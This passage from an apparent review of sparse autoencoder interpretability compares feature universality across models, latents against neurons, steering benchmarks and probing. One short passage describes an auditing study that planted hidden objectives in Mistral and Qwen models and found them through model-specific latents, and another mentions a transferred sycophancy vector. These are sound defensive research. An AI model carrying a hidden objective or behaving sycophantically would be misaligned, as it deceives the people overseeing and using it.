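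The most demanding claim is that matching latents do the same thing to the output. Researchers can test it by removing or steering both latents and comparing how the predictions change. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, work out how this relates to the other measures for two dictionaries trained on one model. If the rest of the model is roughly linear, so that a matrix $J$ converts a change in the activation vector into a change in the output, the similarity of two latents' effects is

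$$s_{\text{effect}}(j,k) = \rho(j,k) \cdot \cos(Jd_j,\ Jd_k),$$

where $\rho$ is the similarity of their activations and $d_j$ and $d_k$ are their directions. A cosine is at most 1, so two latents can't be more alike in their effects than in their activations. The same algebra works for two models with a common vocabulary, if each has its own $J$. Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that activations and directions can disagree so completely that two latents with perpendicular directions always activate together.

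The 2023 results already included pairs of latents with similar activations but different effects. The activations of the two Arabic latents had a correlation of 0.91, but their direct effects on token scores had a correlation of only 0.23. Another pair, for an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE, had a correlation of 0.98 in activations and a negative correlation in effects, although both latents strongly promoted the full stop that comes next. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the mismatch came from tokens that neither model would have predicted anyway. They therefore multiplied each activation by the latent's effect on the token that actually followed. By this measure, latents with similar activations mostly had similar effects. The measure depends on the almost linear path from latent to output in a one-layer model. In a deeper model, later layers can use the same information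 differently.

### The geometry of matched latents

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about geometry on pairs of related open models, such as Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly. Then they listed the directions of the paired latents for each model, in matching order, and compared the two lists in two ways.

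Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each model's list of latents to its main axes of variation. It then finds combinations of axes in one model that correlate with combinations in the other across the paired latents, and averages the correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two latents within each model and checks whether the distances fall in the same order in both models. Rotating either model's coordinates changes neither score. For a baseline, Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs at random and computed both scores again.

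Layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, and an RSA score of 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance, but the RSA score is low, so the models share some broad axes while the detailed distances between latents agree only weakly. In all the model pairs that Lan and colleagues tested layer by layer, middle layers matched best, later layers less well and early layers worst. The first layer matched no better than chance.

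They also compared groups of latents whose strongest activations were on words from one topic:

| Topic | Pythia 70M and 160M | Random pairs | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
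| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

These SVCCA scores compare only one pair of middle layers for each pair of models. The countries group scored well in Pythia but did not pass the significance test in Gemma ($p = 0.07$), so the ranking of topics doesn't carry over from one pair of models to another. The groups are also small. Emotions had only 24 latents in Pythia, and random pairs score higher in small groups because a few points are easier to line up by chance.

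The method's main weakness is that it discards most of the latent pairs. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that activated mostly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five strongest tokens had no word in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs, and only 7% for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Shuffling the remaining pairs shows that the pairing matters, but doesn't test the discarded latents. Removing the punctuation pairs also raised the scores considerably, with SVCCA rising from 0.73 to 0.94 in a comparison of two dictionaries for one small model.

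The text sample was small too, at 22,500 tokens for Gemma. Two latents that activate only on the same single token of a sample have a correlation of 1, so some of the matches between rare latents may be accidental. Good activation matches also didn't guarantee similar geometry, and in one comparison the average activation correlation was around 0.6 but the SVCCA score was 0.03.

### Transformers and Mamba

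In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) kept all the latents and compared models with different architectures, an open Mamba model with 130 million parameters and the similarly sized transformer Pythia 160M. Mamba has no attention and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. They used dictionaries with 24,576 latents at every layer of both models. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest activation correlation with any Mamba latent over a million tokens.

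The best matches between Pythia and Mamba features had an average score of 0.74. To measure how much of the shortfall from 1 came from the architecture, Wang and colleagues repeated the search with a second Pythia model trained from another seed, which gave 0.76, and with new dictionaries for the original Pythia, which gave 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore reduced agreement by only 0.02 more than retraining the model did. The true effect may be slightly larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and so offered twice as many candidates for the best match. Neurons in Pythia and Mamba showed almost no correspondence.

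More than 30% of the Pythia latents had a match above 0.95, but these were mostly simple latents that activate on a single word, prefix or punctuation mark. Latents for more complex patterns typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and those below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. GPT-4o's ratings of each latent's complexity followed the same trend. Wang and colleagues controlled for complexity by subtracting each latent's score with the second Pythia from its score with Mamba. The difference was close to zero for over 60% of latents. This is good evidence that architecture matters little, but it doesn't show that complex features are universal, since a complex latent may match poorly in both comparisons.

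Wang and colleagues also found a similar mechanism in a transformer and in Mamba. When a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, language models tend to predict "B". In a transformer, one attention head records which token came before each position, and a later head uses that record to find "B". Mamba combines "A" and "B" in its state at layer 17, one token after "B". Replacing the state at that layer reduced the score for "B" more than replacing it at any other layer. The steps are analogous, but Wang and colleagues did not measure the similarity numerically.

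### One dictionary for several models

Dictionaries trained separately on two models can divide the same concept differently even if the models represent it in the same way. A joint dictionary avoids this problem because all the models share its latents. The usual design is a crosscoder, which has an encoder and decoder for each model but a single set of latent activations.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) explains that crosscoders have the opposite bias, towards shared latents, because a latent that helps to reconstruct two models reduces the training loss more than one that helps with only one. In artificial data with known concepts, crosscoders learned the concepts belonging to one model later than the shared ones. In a crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama contributed to the reconstruction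 of Qwen. A high proportion of shared latents in a crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that the models share that many of their features.

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the latents for features found in only one model and blocked their connections to the other. These included a Qwen latent for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. To check that the reserved latents were exclusive to one model, they fitted a separate linear map between the models, used it to transfer each latent's direction, and steered both models. A language model then rated how similar the results were. It gave the lowest rating to the reserved latents more often than to the most one-sided latents of an ordinary crosscoder. This confirms that some features differ between models, but the 5% was a design choice, not an estimate of how many differ.

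Some effects transferred between the models through the shared latents. The researchers found a steering vector for sycophancy in Llama without using the crosscoder. When they translated it through the shared latents and applied it to Qwen, Qwen behaved in a very similar way.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four base models from different developers: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The models have different tokenizers, so a program first cut the text into short spans that all four could end at the same place. If $a_m$ is the list of latent activations from model $m$'s encoder, the dictionary keeps the latents

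$$I = \text{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right),$$

with $k = 128$. Dividing by the length of $a_m$ gives the models a roughly equal say. Without this step in an early test, Gemma's large activations supplied 93% of the total. For half of the training, a single model chosen at random selects the latents for all four, so that each learns to use the dictionary alone. The loss also requires every model's latent activations to reconstruct the other models' vectors.

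The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. With latents selected separately for each model, the median correlation between two models' activations of the same latent was 0.785. Ognev and colleagues also matched latents between separately trained dictionaries for the four models, and the median best correlation was only about 0.45, compared with 0.77 for two dictionaries for the same Qwen model.

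On an average token, 59 of the 128 latents were selected independently in all four models, against about 3 expected by chance. These common latents alone explained 72.5% of the variance. Over 100,000 tokens, 10,776 latents were active on more than 0.1% of tokens in every model, 1,650 in two or three models and 1,144 in only one. Another 19,190 did not pass that threshold in any model. The model-specific group is unreliable, since only 22% of the latents that Ognev and colleagues had assigned to it using 20,000 tokens remained in it with the larger sample.

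The models were less alike in the geometry of their latents and in how those latents affect the output. The common latents had an SVCCA score of 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and an RSA score of 0.31. Scores for how each latent affects the output had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. In some cases, steering the same latent moved all four models towards the same concept, but steering latents that detect particular tokens never had an effect.

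The loss rewards agreement directly, so 0.785 is not an unbiased measure of how much the models share. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the requirement to reconstruct other models' activations lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. However, each encoder is linear until it removes negative values, so it can make a latent activate on the same tokens as in the other models only if the model's activations already contain something close to that signal. Ognev and colleagues also froze the dictionary and trained a new encoder and decoder for a model that had not been used to build it. When they left out each of the four models in turn, the added model reached the same median correlation of 0.785, although training again pushed it to use the existing latents.

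In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) use adapters to translate each model's activations into a common space, then train a single dictionary on that space. Any two of the four models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents, an overlap score of about 0.6. OLMo, whose activations were not used to train the dictionary, did equally well. Because the activations are translated first, this result mostly tests how well the adapters align the models.

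In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) learn a reference set of latents from several models and fit a new decoder to attach another model. To allow for differences between models, they use a second set of latents for whatever the reference set fails to capture. When they planted hidden objectives in Mistral and Qwen models, the top-ranked latent in this second set identified the objective in all six runs. The reference set can therefore fail to capture behaviour that matters for safety.

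### Three ways to overestimate agreement

Models trained on similar text might have matching latents because the text has regularities that any dictionary would pick up. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the weights of their trained transformer. A dictionary for the shuffled model had many latents for single tokens, but the researchers could not make much sense of the others. Lan and colleagues compared a normal Pythia 70M with a randomised one and found very little similarity in their geometry. Only 1% of pairs passed their filters, but with their own dictionaries only 2% to 4% passed between trained models, so the contrast between trained and randomised models is smaller than it looks.

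These controls show that training the model matters, but not whether two models trained on different text would still match. Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile, and their average match was only 0.07 below the figure for two dictionaries on one model. In the four-family comparison, the corresponding gap was 0.32. Those models had different developers, training data and tokenizers, and Ognev and colleagues searched one layer per model instead of all layers. Any of these differences could explain the larger gap, but the gap is still a reason not to extend the Mamba result to unrelated models.

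| Study | Training text of the models | Latents for single tokens | Latents in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | The same | Not separated | All except dead and extremely rare ones |
| Lan and colleagues | The same or related | Favoured by the shared-word filter | Usually 10% to 30% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same | Ratings of complexity | All, using only the best match for each |
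| Ognev and colleagues | Different developers, overlap unknown | Under 2% of latents | About 84%, without matching |

Single-token latents are the easiest to match but the least informative, since any language model has to distinguish its input words. Ognev and colleagues handled this problem best. When they sorted tokens by frequency, type of content and position, all four models still agreed on 52 to 60 of the 128 latents in each group. Their dictionary also avoids the search for best pairs, which raises scores by picking the highest of many thousands of correlations, but joint training introduces a different bias.

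### A common core

The evidence doesn't support universality for most latents in separately trained dictionaries. Across the four model families, only 35% of latents had a match with a correlation above 0.5. This figure probably understates what the models share, because separate dictionaries for a single model also differ. In the joint dictionary, 86% of latents had a correlation above 0.5, which probably overstates what the models share.

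The claim that models share a core of frequently used latents has much better support. Four unrelated models independently used many of the same latents, and those latents accounted for most of the reconstruction. The claim about whole subspaces is weaker than it first appears, because Lan and colleagues found high similarity only among the minority of latents that passed their filters, and mostly on the less strict of their two measures.

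Universality in the core also mainly concerns when latents activate. Models with the same latent often use it differently. The joint dictionary's moderate agreement on output effects comes from models with only 1 to 2 billion parameters, at one depth and on English text. The comparisons provide little evidence about rare concepts such as individual landmarks, because most rare latents activated too seldom in these samples to show whether all the models use them.

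## Feature interpretability and steering against controls and baselines

Two models can share a latent and use it differently, so the text that activates a latent doesn't establish what the latent does. Templeton and colleagues made claims about both in their 2024 study of Sonnet, reporting that latents are easier to interpret than neurons and that steering a latent changes Sonnet's behaviour in the way its label predicts. Researchers working on open models have also found interpretable latents that can be used for steering. But when they compared latents with neurons, untrained models and simpler methods, the results were much less favourable to dictionaries than the 2024 study suggested.

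### Latents and neurons in Sonnet

Sonnet's dictionaries decompose the residual stream, which contains the summed output of every earlier MLP. Latents could therefore be copies of single neurons, which would make the dictionary pointless. To check, Templeton and colleagues correlated the activations of a random subset of latents from the 1-million-latent dictionary with those of every neuron in all preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. At a correlation of 0.3, a neuron accounts for only 9% of the variance in the latent's activation. The test doesn't rule out that a latent is the sum of a few neurons.

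They then compared how easy latents and neurons are to interpret. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and used them to predict activations on new text. On average, the predictions were significantly better for latents. The researchers also examined 50 of each and found that the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts. Because the same model explained both groups, a weak explainer could account for the difference by itself only if it were worse at explaining neurons than latents.

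### Ratings of the open dictionaries

Before releasing Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind had people rate latents for Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues reprint the results. Five raters judged 405 latents from 81 dictionaries, each with 131,000 latents. For each latent, they saw examples from the full range of activation strengths and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether it mostly had a single meaning. JumpReLU, TopK and gated dictionaries received similar ratings.

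An automated test covered 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries. Google's Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent from passages marked with activation values, then estimated the latent's activation on every token of the same passages with the values hidden. The average correlation between the estimated and true values again differed little between dictionary types. These scores aren't comparable with those from Claude 3 Opus, which had the harder task of predicting activations on new text.

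For Llama Scope, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe 768 latents from three layers of Llama 3.1 8B and grade them from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). They also checked some by hand, and both methods rated about 10% of the latents uninterpretable. The other 90% aren't necessarily well understood, because a grade of 2 required only a broad theme and the manual check didn't distinguish between grades 2 and 5. GPT-4o was also shown only the 20 passages that activated each latent most strongly, which make a latent look more consistent than it is.

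Neither set of ratings included neurons, so they show that latents in open models are often interpretable, but not that they are more interpretable than neurons. Paulo and colleagues compared latents with neurons in open models in 2024 and agreed with Anthropic. They found the latents much easier to interpret, even when they kept only the most active neurons on each token to make the neurons as sparse as the latents.

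### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

Gemma's automated test had one useful control, a dictionary with random weights. Its latents scored clearly above zero but far below those of trained dictionaries, so training the dictionary matters. The control does not show whether the subject model needs any training.

In 2025, a group at the University of Bristol trained dictionaries on Pythia models and on copies of them with randomised weights. The copies had learned nothing from text, but the latents in their dictionaries received automated interpretability scores similar to those for the trained models.

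Even a random network gives each input token its own vector and partly preserves it from layer to layer, so a dictionary can learn a latent that activates only on the word "bridge". The explanation "the word bridge" is correct and would score almost perfectly, although the network does nothing with the word. The Bristol researchers suggest that text itself may have the sparse structure that dictionaries are trained to extract, and that random networks largely preserve it.

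Their result seems to conflict with that of Bricken and colleagues, who found few interpretable latents in their shuffled-weights control except those for single tokens. The two findings are compatible if average scores rate single-token latents as highly as abstract ones. In the Bristol experiments, too, latents from trained models were less closely tied to particular tokens. In a January 2026 revision of their paper, the Bristol researchers accept that some latents of trained models clearly come from learned computation. They criticize aggregate scores because these often don't show whether a dictionary has found such latents.

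For Sonnet, this weakens the average over 100 random latents more than it weakens the individual cases. One latent in the 1M dictionary activated on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also activated on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function. These cases share no single word or symbol, so a network that only preserved its input tokens would be very unlikely to produce such a latent.

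### The dispute over neurons

The case for dictionaries also depends on neurons being hard to interpret, and in autumn 2026 several researchers argued that they aren't. One of them, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked on some of the studies that first made neurons look hopeless to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

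Part of the change comes from counting poles. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the input $x$,

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x),$$

and the neuron adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $g$, $u$ and $w$ are learned vectors. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. When the first factor is large and positive, $a$ takes the sign of the second, so the neuron can add either $w$ or $-w$. Someone who looks at its strongest activations of both signs together may see two unrelated topics where each sign has only one. Dictionaries for the residual stream already separate signs in this way, with their pairs of opposite latents.

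Cammarata also counts as one job some behavior that an earlier rater might have called polysemantic. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and treats the result as a single job with offshoots. He describes the 90% as preliminary and says it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

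According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), some researchers reacted sharply to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford said it was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, since one can label most of a model's parts without knowing how they work together.

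The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations among its expert neurons raised the language-model loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

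Random text makes this an easy test. Suppose a neuron activates in one passage out of 100, and the judge is right 95% of the time, both on passages that activate it and on those that don't. In 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but wrongly flag 495 of the others, so only 16% of its flags would be correct. Tigges and colleagues also ran harder tests. They removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

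The sparsity result looks different across models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post by inneratom-ai (2026), reports how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the Goodfire model, the rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%, once the count included a shared block that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

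The 286,000 neurons average about 4,600 for each of Gemma 3 27B's 62 layers, while fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token in Sonnet's dictionaries. However, with 50 latents per token, Llama Scope's wider dictionary raised Llama's loss by 0.162 at a single layer, which would be 8% if the original loss were 2. Explaining one behaviour may also take far fewer neurons than preserving all of the model's behaviours. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as latents for tracing circuits.

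Two weeks after the Goodfire paper, Anthropic published a partial case for neurons, although its own earlier work had moved much of the field from neurons to dictionaries. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpret a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream instead of by what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases. An automated description of the text that activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

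They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is consistent with the 2024 finding that Sonnet's neurons activate in unrelated contexts, since a neuron can do that and still contribute only one concept each time. But it casts doubt on the inference that such neurons are uninterpretable.

The 2026 figures can't show whether neurons are now as interpretable as latents, because they come from different models, more capable explainers and looser definitions of a single meaning. Latents might also score better under those conditions. A fair repeat of Anthropic's comparison would use the same agents to describe latents and single neuron poles in one open model, and score both on the same text.

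### Steering Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues steered Sonnet with individual latents to test what each one does. Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when they set the latent for the bridge to ten times its highest observed activation. When they set the code-error latent to three times its maximum, Sonnet responded to correct code with an invented error message. At minus five times the maximum, it ignored a real bug and gave the output the corrected code would have produced. When they also added an extra line prompt at the end, Sonnet rewrote the code without the bug, though this result was sensitive to the exact wording.

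Another latent activates on functions that perform addition. Sonnet normally answered 2 when asked for the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. When the latent was set to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet answered 3 and said that the function returns a sum.

These are strong tests of the labels, because the researchers chose each label from text that activates the latent and then applied the latent where it was inactive. A network with random weights couldn't pass them. But they are selected cases, and the same outputs are easy to get in other ways, such as asking Sonnet to pretend to be a bridge. In August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues listed comparing latents with other steering vectors as an open problem that Gemma Scope might help with.

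### Steering against prompts and simple vectors

Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published such a comparison in January 2025. Their benchmark, AxBench, uses 500 concepts taken from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept has a latent that supposedly represents it. The task is to make a chat version of Gemma 2 2B or 9B include the concept while it follows an unrelated instruction. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, $c$, for how well it follows the instruction, $i$, and for fluency, $f$. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

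$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer graded 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. A fluent reply about being a bridge, given to someone who wanted a recipe, would get 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, and so 0 overall. By this standard Anthropic's best-known demonstration might well have failed.

The simplest of the competing vectors, the difference in means, is the average activation on text that contains the concept minus the average on text that doesn't. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction from labelled examples. AxBench also tested how well each method detects the concept in text, measured by AUC (chance is 0.5). The scores are averages over two layers in each of the two models:

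| Method | Needs labelled examples | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Latent chosen by its label | No | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | Yes | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Latents chosen by their labels did worse than all three competitors on both tasks. When the researchers instead used labelled examples to find the latent that best detects each concept, detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92 (last row). Selecting by label had therefore often missed a better detector in the same dictionary. Steering didn't improve, so a latent that detects a concept well isn't necessarily good at producing it.

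Templeton and colleagues list among their main results that a latent can steer a model in line with its label, which they present as an extension of earlier work that steered models by other methods. AxBench doesn't refute this, since many latents could work even if the average score is low. It is strong evidence, for Gemma 2, against the separate claim that latents are the best way to steer a model, which the demonstrations on Sonnet did not test.

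### Choosing latents by their effect

Later in 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov showed that much of the problem came from how researchers choose latents. They gave each latent two scores. The input score measures how well the latent captures a pattern in the text that activates it, and the output score measures how reliably steering with the latent promotes the tokens it seems to represent. Few latents scored highly on both. Researchers usually label latents based on the text that activates them, which favours latents with high input scores, and these are often poor choices for steering.

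Removing latents with low output scores improved steering by a factor of two to three and made it competitive with supervised methods. The same improvement would raise the AxBench average to roughly 0.33 to 0.5, above the difference in means but still well below prompting. Filtering raises the average partly by excluding failures, so it doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose only latent has a low output score.

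This selection effect also affects comparisons with Sonnet. Anthropic published examples of latents that steer well, whereas AxBench chose latents by their labels, so results could look stronger on Sonnet than on Gemma even if the two dictionaries were equally good. Sonnet's dictionary may also be better because it is far wider, but nobody has published AxBench scores for it.

Neurons may be an alternative that takes less compute. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons in open models steer about as well as trained methods. The researchers chose the neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, much as Arad and colleagues recommend for latents. The same neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search.

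### Probing

Detection is a natural use for a dictionary. If one latent represents a concept, a classifier that uses a few latents should need fewer examples than one that uses the whole activation vector, and should be less likely to be misled by irrelevant patterns. He and colleagues note that Anthropic had already used latents to predict harmful content in 2024.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this reasoning in 2025 on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope. They chose conditions where latents ought to help, including very few examples, rare positive cases, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. They compared the latents with standard classifiers trained directly on activations, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours.

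The evaluation simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data, rather than counting which method won most often. Adding classifiers based on latents to the options did not consistently improve the practitioner's results on test data, although these classifiers won on some individual tasks. This design is fairer than picking out the tasks where latents won, because with 113 tasks almost any reasonable method will come first on a few.

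The researchers also looked for benefits beyond accuracy. They could use latents to find bad labels in a dataset or to detect that a classifier was relying on an irrelevant clue. But when they looked for alternatives, simple methods that didn't use a dictionary worked about as well.

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in detecting harmful intent in users' requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe on the residual stream was nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests absent from its training data. A classifier based on a single latent couldn't fit even the training data, as one would expect if absorption had kept general latents from firing on some of the examples they should cover. A classifier using about 20 latents did well on the kinds of requests in its training data but clearly worse on new kinds.

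Gemma Scope's dictionaries might have been unsuitable because most of their training text was not conversation, so Smith and colleagues trained dictionaries on chat data. This closed about half of the gap. They also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes again did worse on unfamiliar requests, so some of the relevant information was in the reconstruction error, and no choice of latents could recover it.

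The team decided to give work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though Google still released Gemma Scope 2 that December. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted over the past year, away from fully decomposing models and towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The reasons given include the need to investigate misbehaviour by deployed models, so the change isn't a judgment of the latents found in Sonnet.

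The steering and probing benchmarks also don't test whether a dictionary helps researchers find concepts they weren't already looking for, which is where it has the clearest advantage. The benchmarks specify the concept in advance, and most of the successful competitors need labelled examples of it. A researcher who doesn't know what to look for can't write those examples or the right prompt. Anthropic found the code-error latent by looking at which latents activated on faulty code, and only afterwards worked out how many kinds of error it covered. To measure this advantage, a benchmark would have to hide a behaviour in an open model and compare how often researchers find it with and without a dictionary.

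## What an open-model result says about a closed model

Prompts and simple classifiers did better than latents on Gemma 2, though Anthropic's demonstrations on Sonnet might have led people to expect more of latents. How much such results should lower confidence in the claims about Sonnet depends on why results differed between the two models and on what kind of claim Anthropic made.

### Why an open test can fail

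A finding from a closed model can fail to replicate in an open one, or replicate more weakly, for at least six reasons. Each has a consequence that researchers can check without access to the closed model.

| Explanation | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| Smaller subject model | The effect grows with model size within one family, with the same recipe and comparable widths |
| Narrower dictionary | The effect appears on the same activations once the dictionary is wider |
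| Other training text or layer | The effect appears after retraining on matching text, or at another depth of the same model |
| Another training recipe | Two recipes give different answers on the same activations at the same width |
| Stricter measure | The original, looser measure finds the effect in the open model's latents |
| False original claim | None of these changes restores the effect, and the original measure finds it even in a network with random weights |

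A single failed replication rarely identifies the cause of the mismatch. Gemma 2 2B with a 16K dictionary differs from Sonnet with a 34M one in model size, dictionary width, training text and sparsity rule, and often in the relative depth of the layer. It makes sense to start with checks that need no training, first applying the original measure to existing latents, then trying another width or layer from a public suite. Researchers can then train a new dictionary only if the mismatch remains. For dead latents, this kind of work has already pointed to the training recipe as the main cause.

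Gemma Scope 2 is the best public suite for separating the effects of model size and dictionary width. McDougall and colleagues used one recipe for five models, the largest of which is 100 times the size of the smallest. They trained residual-stream dictionaries with 16K, 64K, 256K and 1M latents at four depths, between about 25% and 85% of the way through each model. Larger models have activation vectors with more dimensions, so dictionaries of equal width have fewer latents per dimension. Gemma 3 27B's vectors have 4.7 times as many dimensions as the 1B model's, so a 256K dictionary for the 27B model has about 49 latents per dimension, close to the 57 in a 64K dictionary for the 1B model. If an effect grows with model size both at equal width and at a similar number of latents per dimension, width is unlikely to be the cause. The suite is less useful for testing the effect of the recipe,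 since nearly all its dictionaries share one, except for a few that had further training to preserve the model's predictions.

Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's measurements on Sonnet, but they can ask whether a measurement would have given the same result if the claim were false. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders and several other methods have a similar problem, since they can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical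 estimate and test it against a stated alternative.

A randomised copy of an open model can serve as a control for a finding in a closed model. If the effect is just as strong in the randomised copy under the original measure, the evidence from the closed model was too weak to support the claim. The claim could still be true, but only the closed model's developer could then determine whether it is.

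### Four classes of claim

Templeton and colleagues distinguish the claim that interpretable latents exist from the stronger claim that most latents are interpretable. They use their first examples, including the Golden Gate Bridge latent, to support only the first claim, and take up the second later in the paper. Claims about trends and about a model's basic units also need separate treatment.

Anthropic tested the bridge latent in Sonnet itself, by looking at what activates it and by steering with it. Failing to find a counterpart in Gemma would not overturn this evidence that it exists in Sonnet. An open-model result could do so if it exposed a flaw in the shared method, for instance by showing that random directions steer a model just as specifically.

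Some claims are about rates across a whole dictionary, such as the claim that latents are on average easier to interpret than neurons. These rates depend on the training recipe, the sample and the grader, so a failed replication on an open model counts against the original claim only to the extent that these match. If they match closely and the rates still differ a lot, either the models differ or the original figure was wrong.

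Anthropic reported that Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does. If sharing grows with size, a weak result on one small open model is expected. If sharing stayed the same across Gemma 3's hundredfold range of sizes, that would be much harder to reconcile with Anthropic's claim.

The strongest reading of the closed-model studies is that the latents are the model's own units and that any good dictionary would find them. Anthropic's papers encourage this reading by calling dictionary entries "features", though Templeton and colleagues also say that their set is incomplete. A failure in an open model is strong evidence against this reading, because the claim is about what dictionary training recovers in general. Dictionaries trained on a single open model already change with the dictionary's width and the random seed, even when they are of the ReLU type that Anthropic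 used.

Neurons, which Tigges and colleagues consider interpretable in themselves, are an alternative to latents as units for describing a model. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If people can understand an open model through either its latents or its neurons, then being able to understand Sonnet through its latents is little evidence that latents are its only natural parts.

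### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much one open test should matter. If $T$ means that the closed-model claim is true and $S$ that the open test succeeds, then

$$P(T \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(S \mid T)\,P(T) + P(S \mid \text{not } T)\,P(\text{not } T)}.$$

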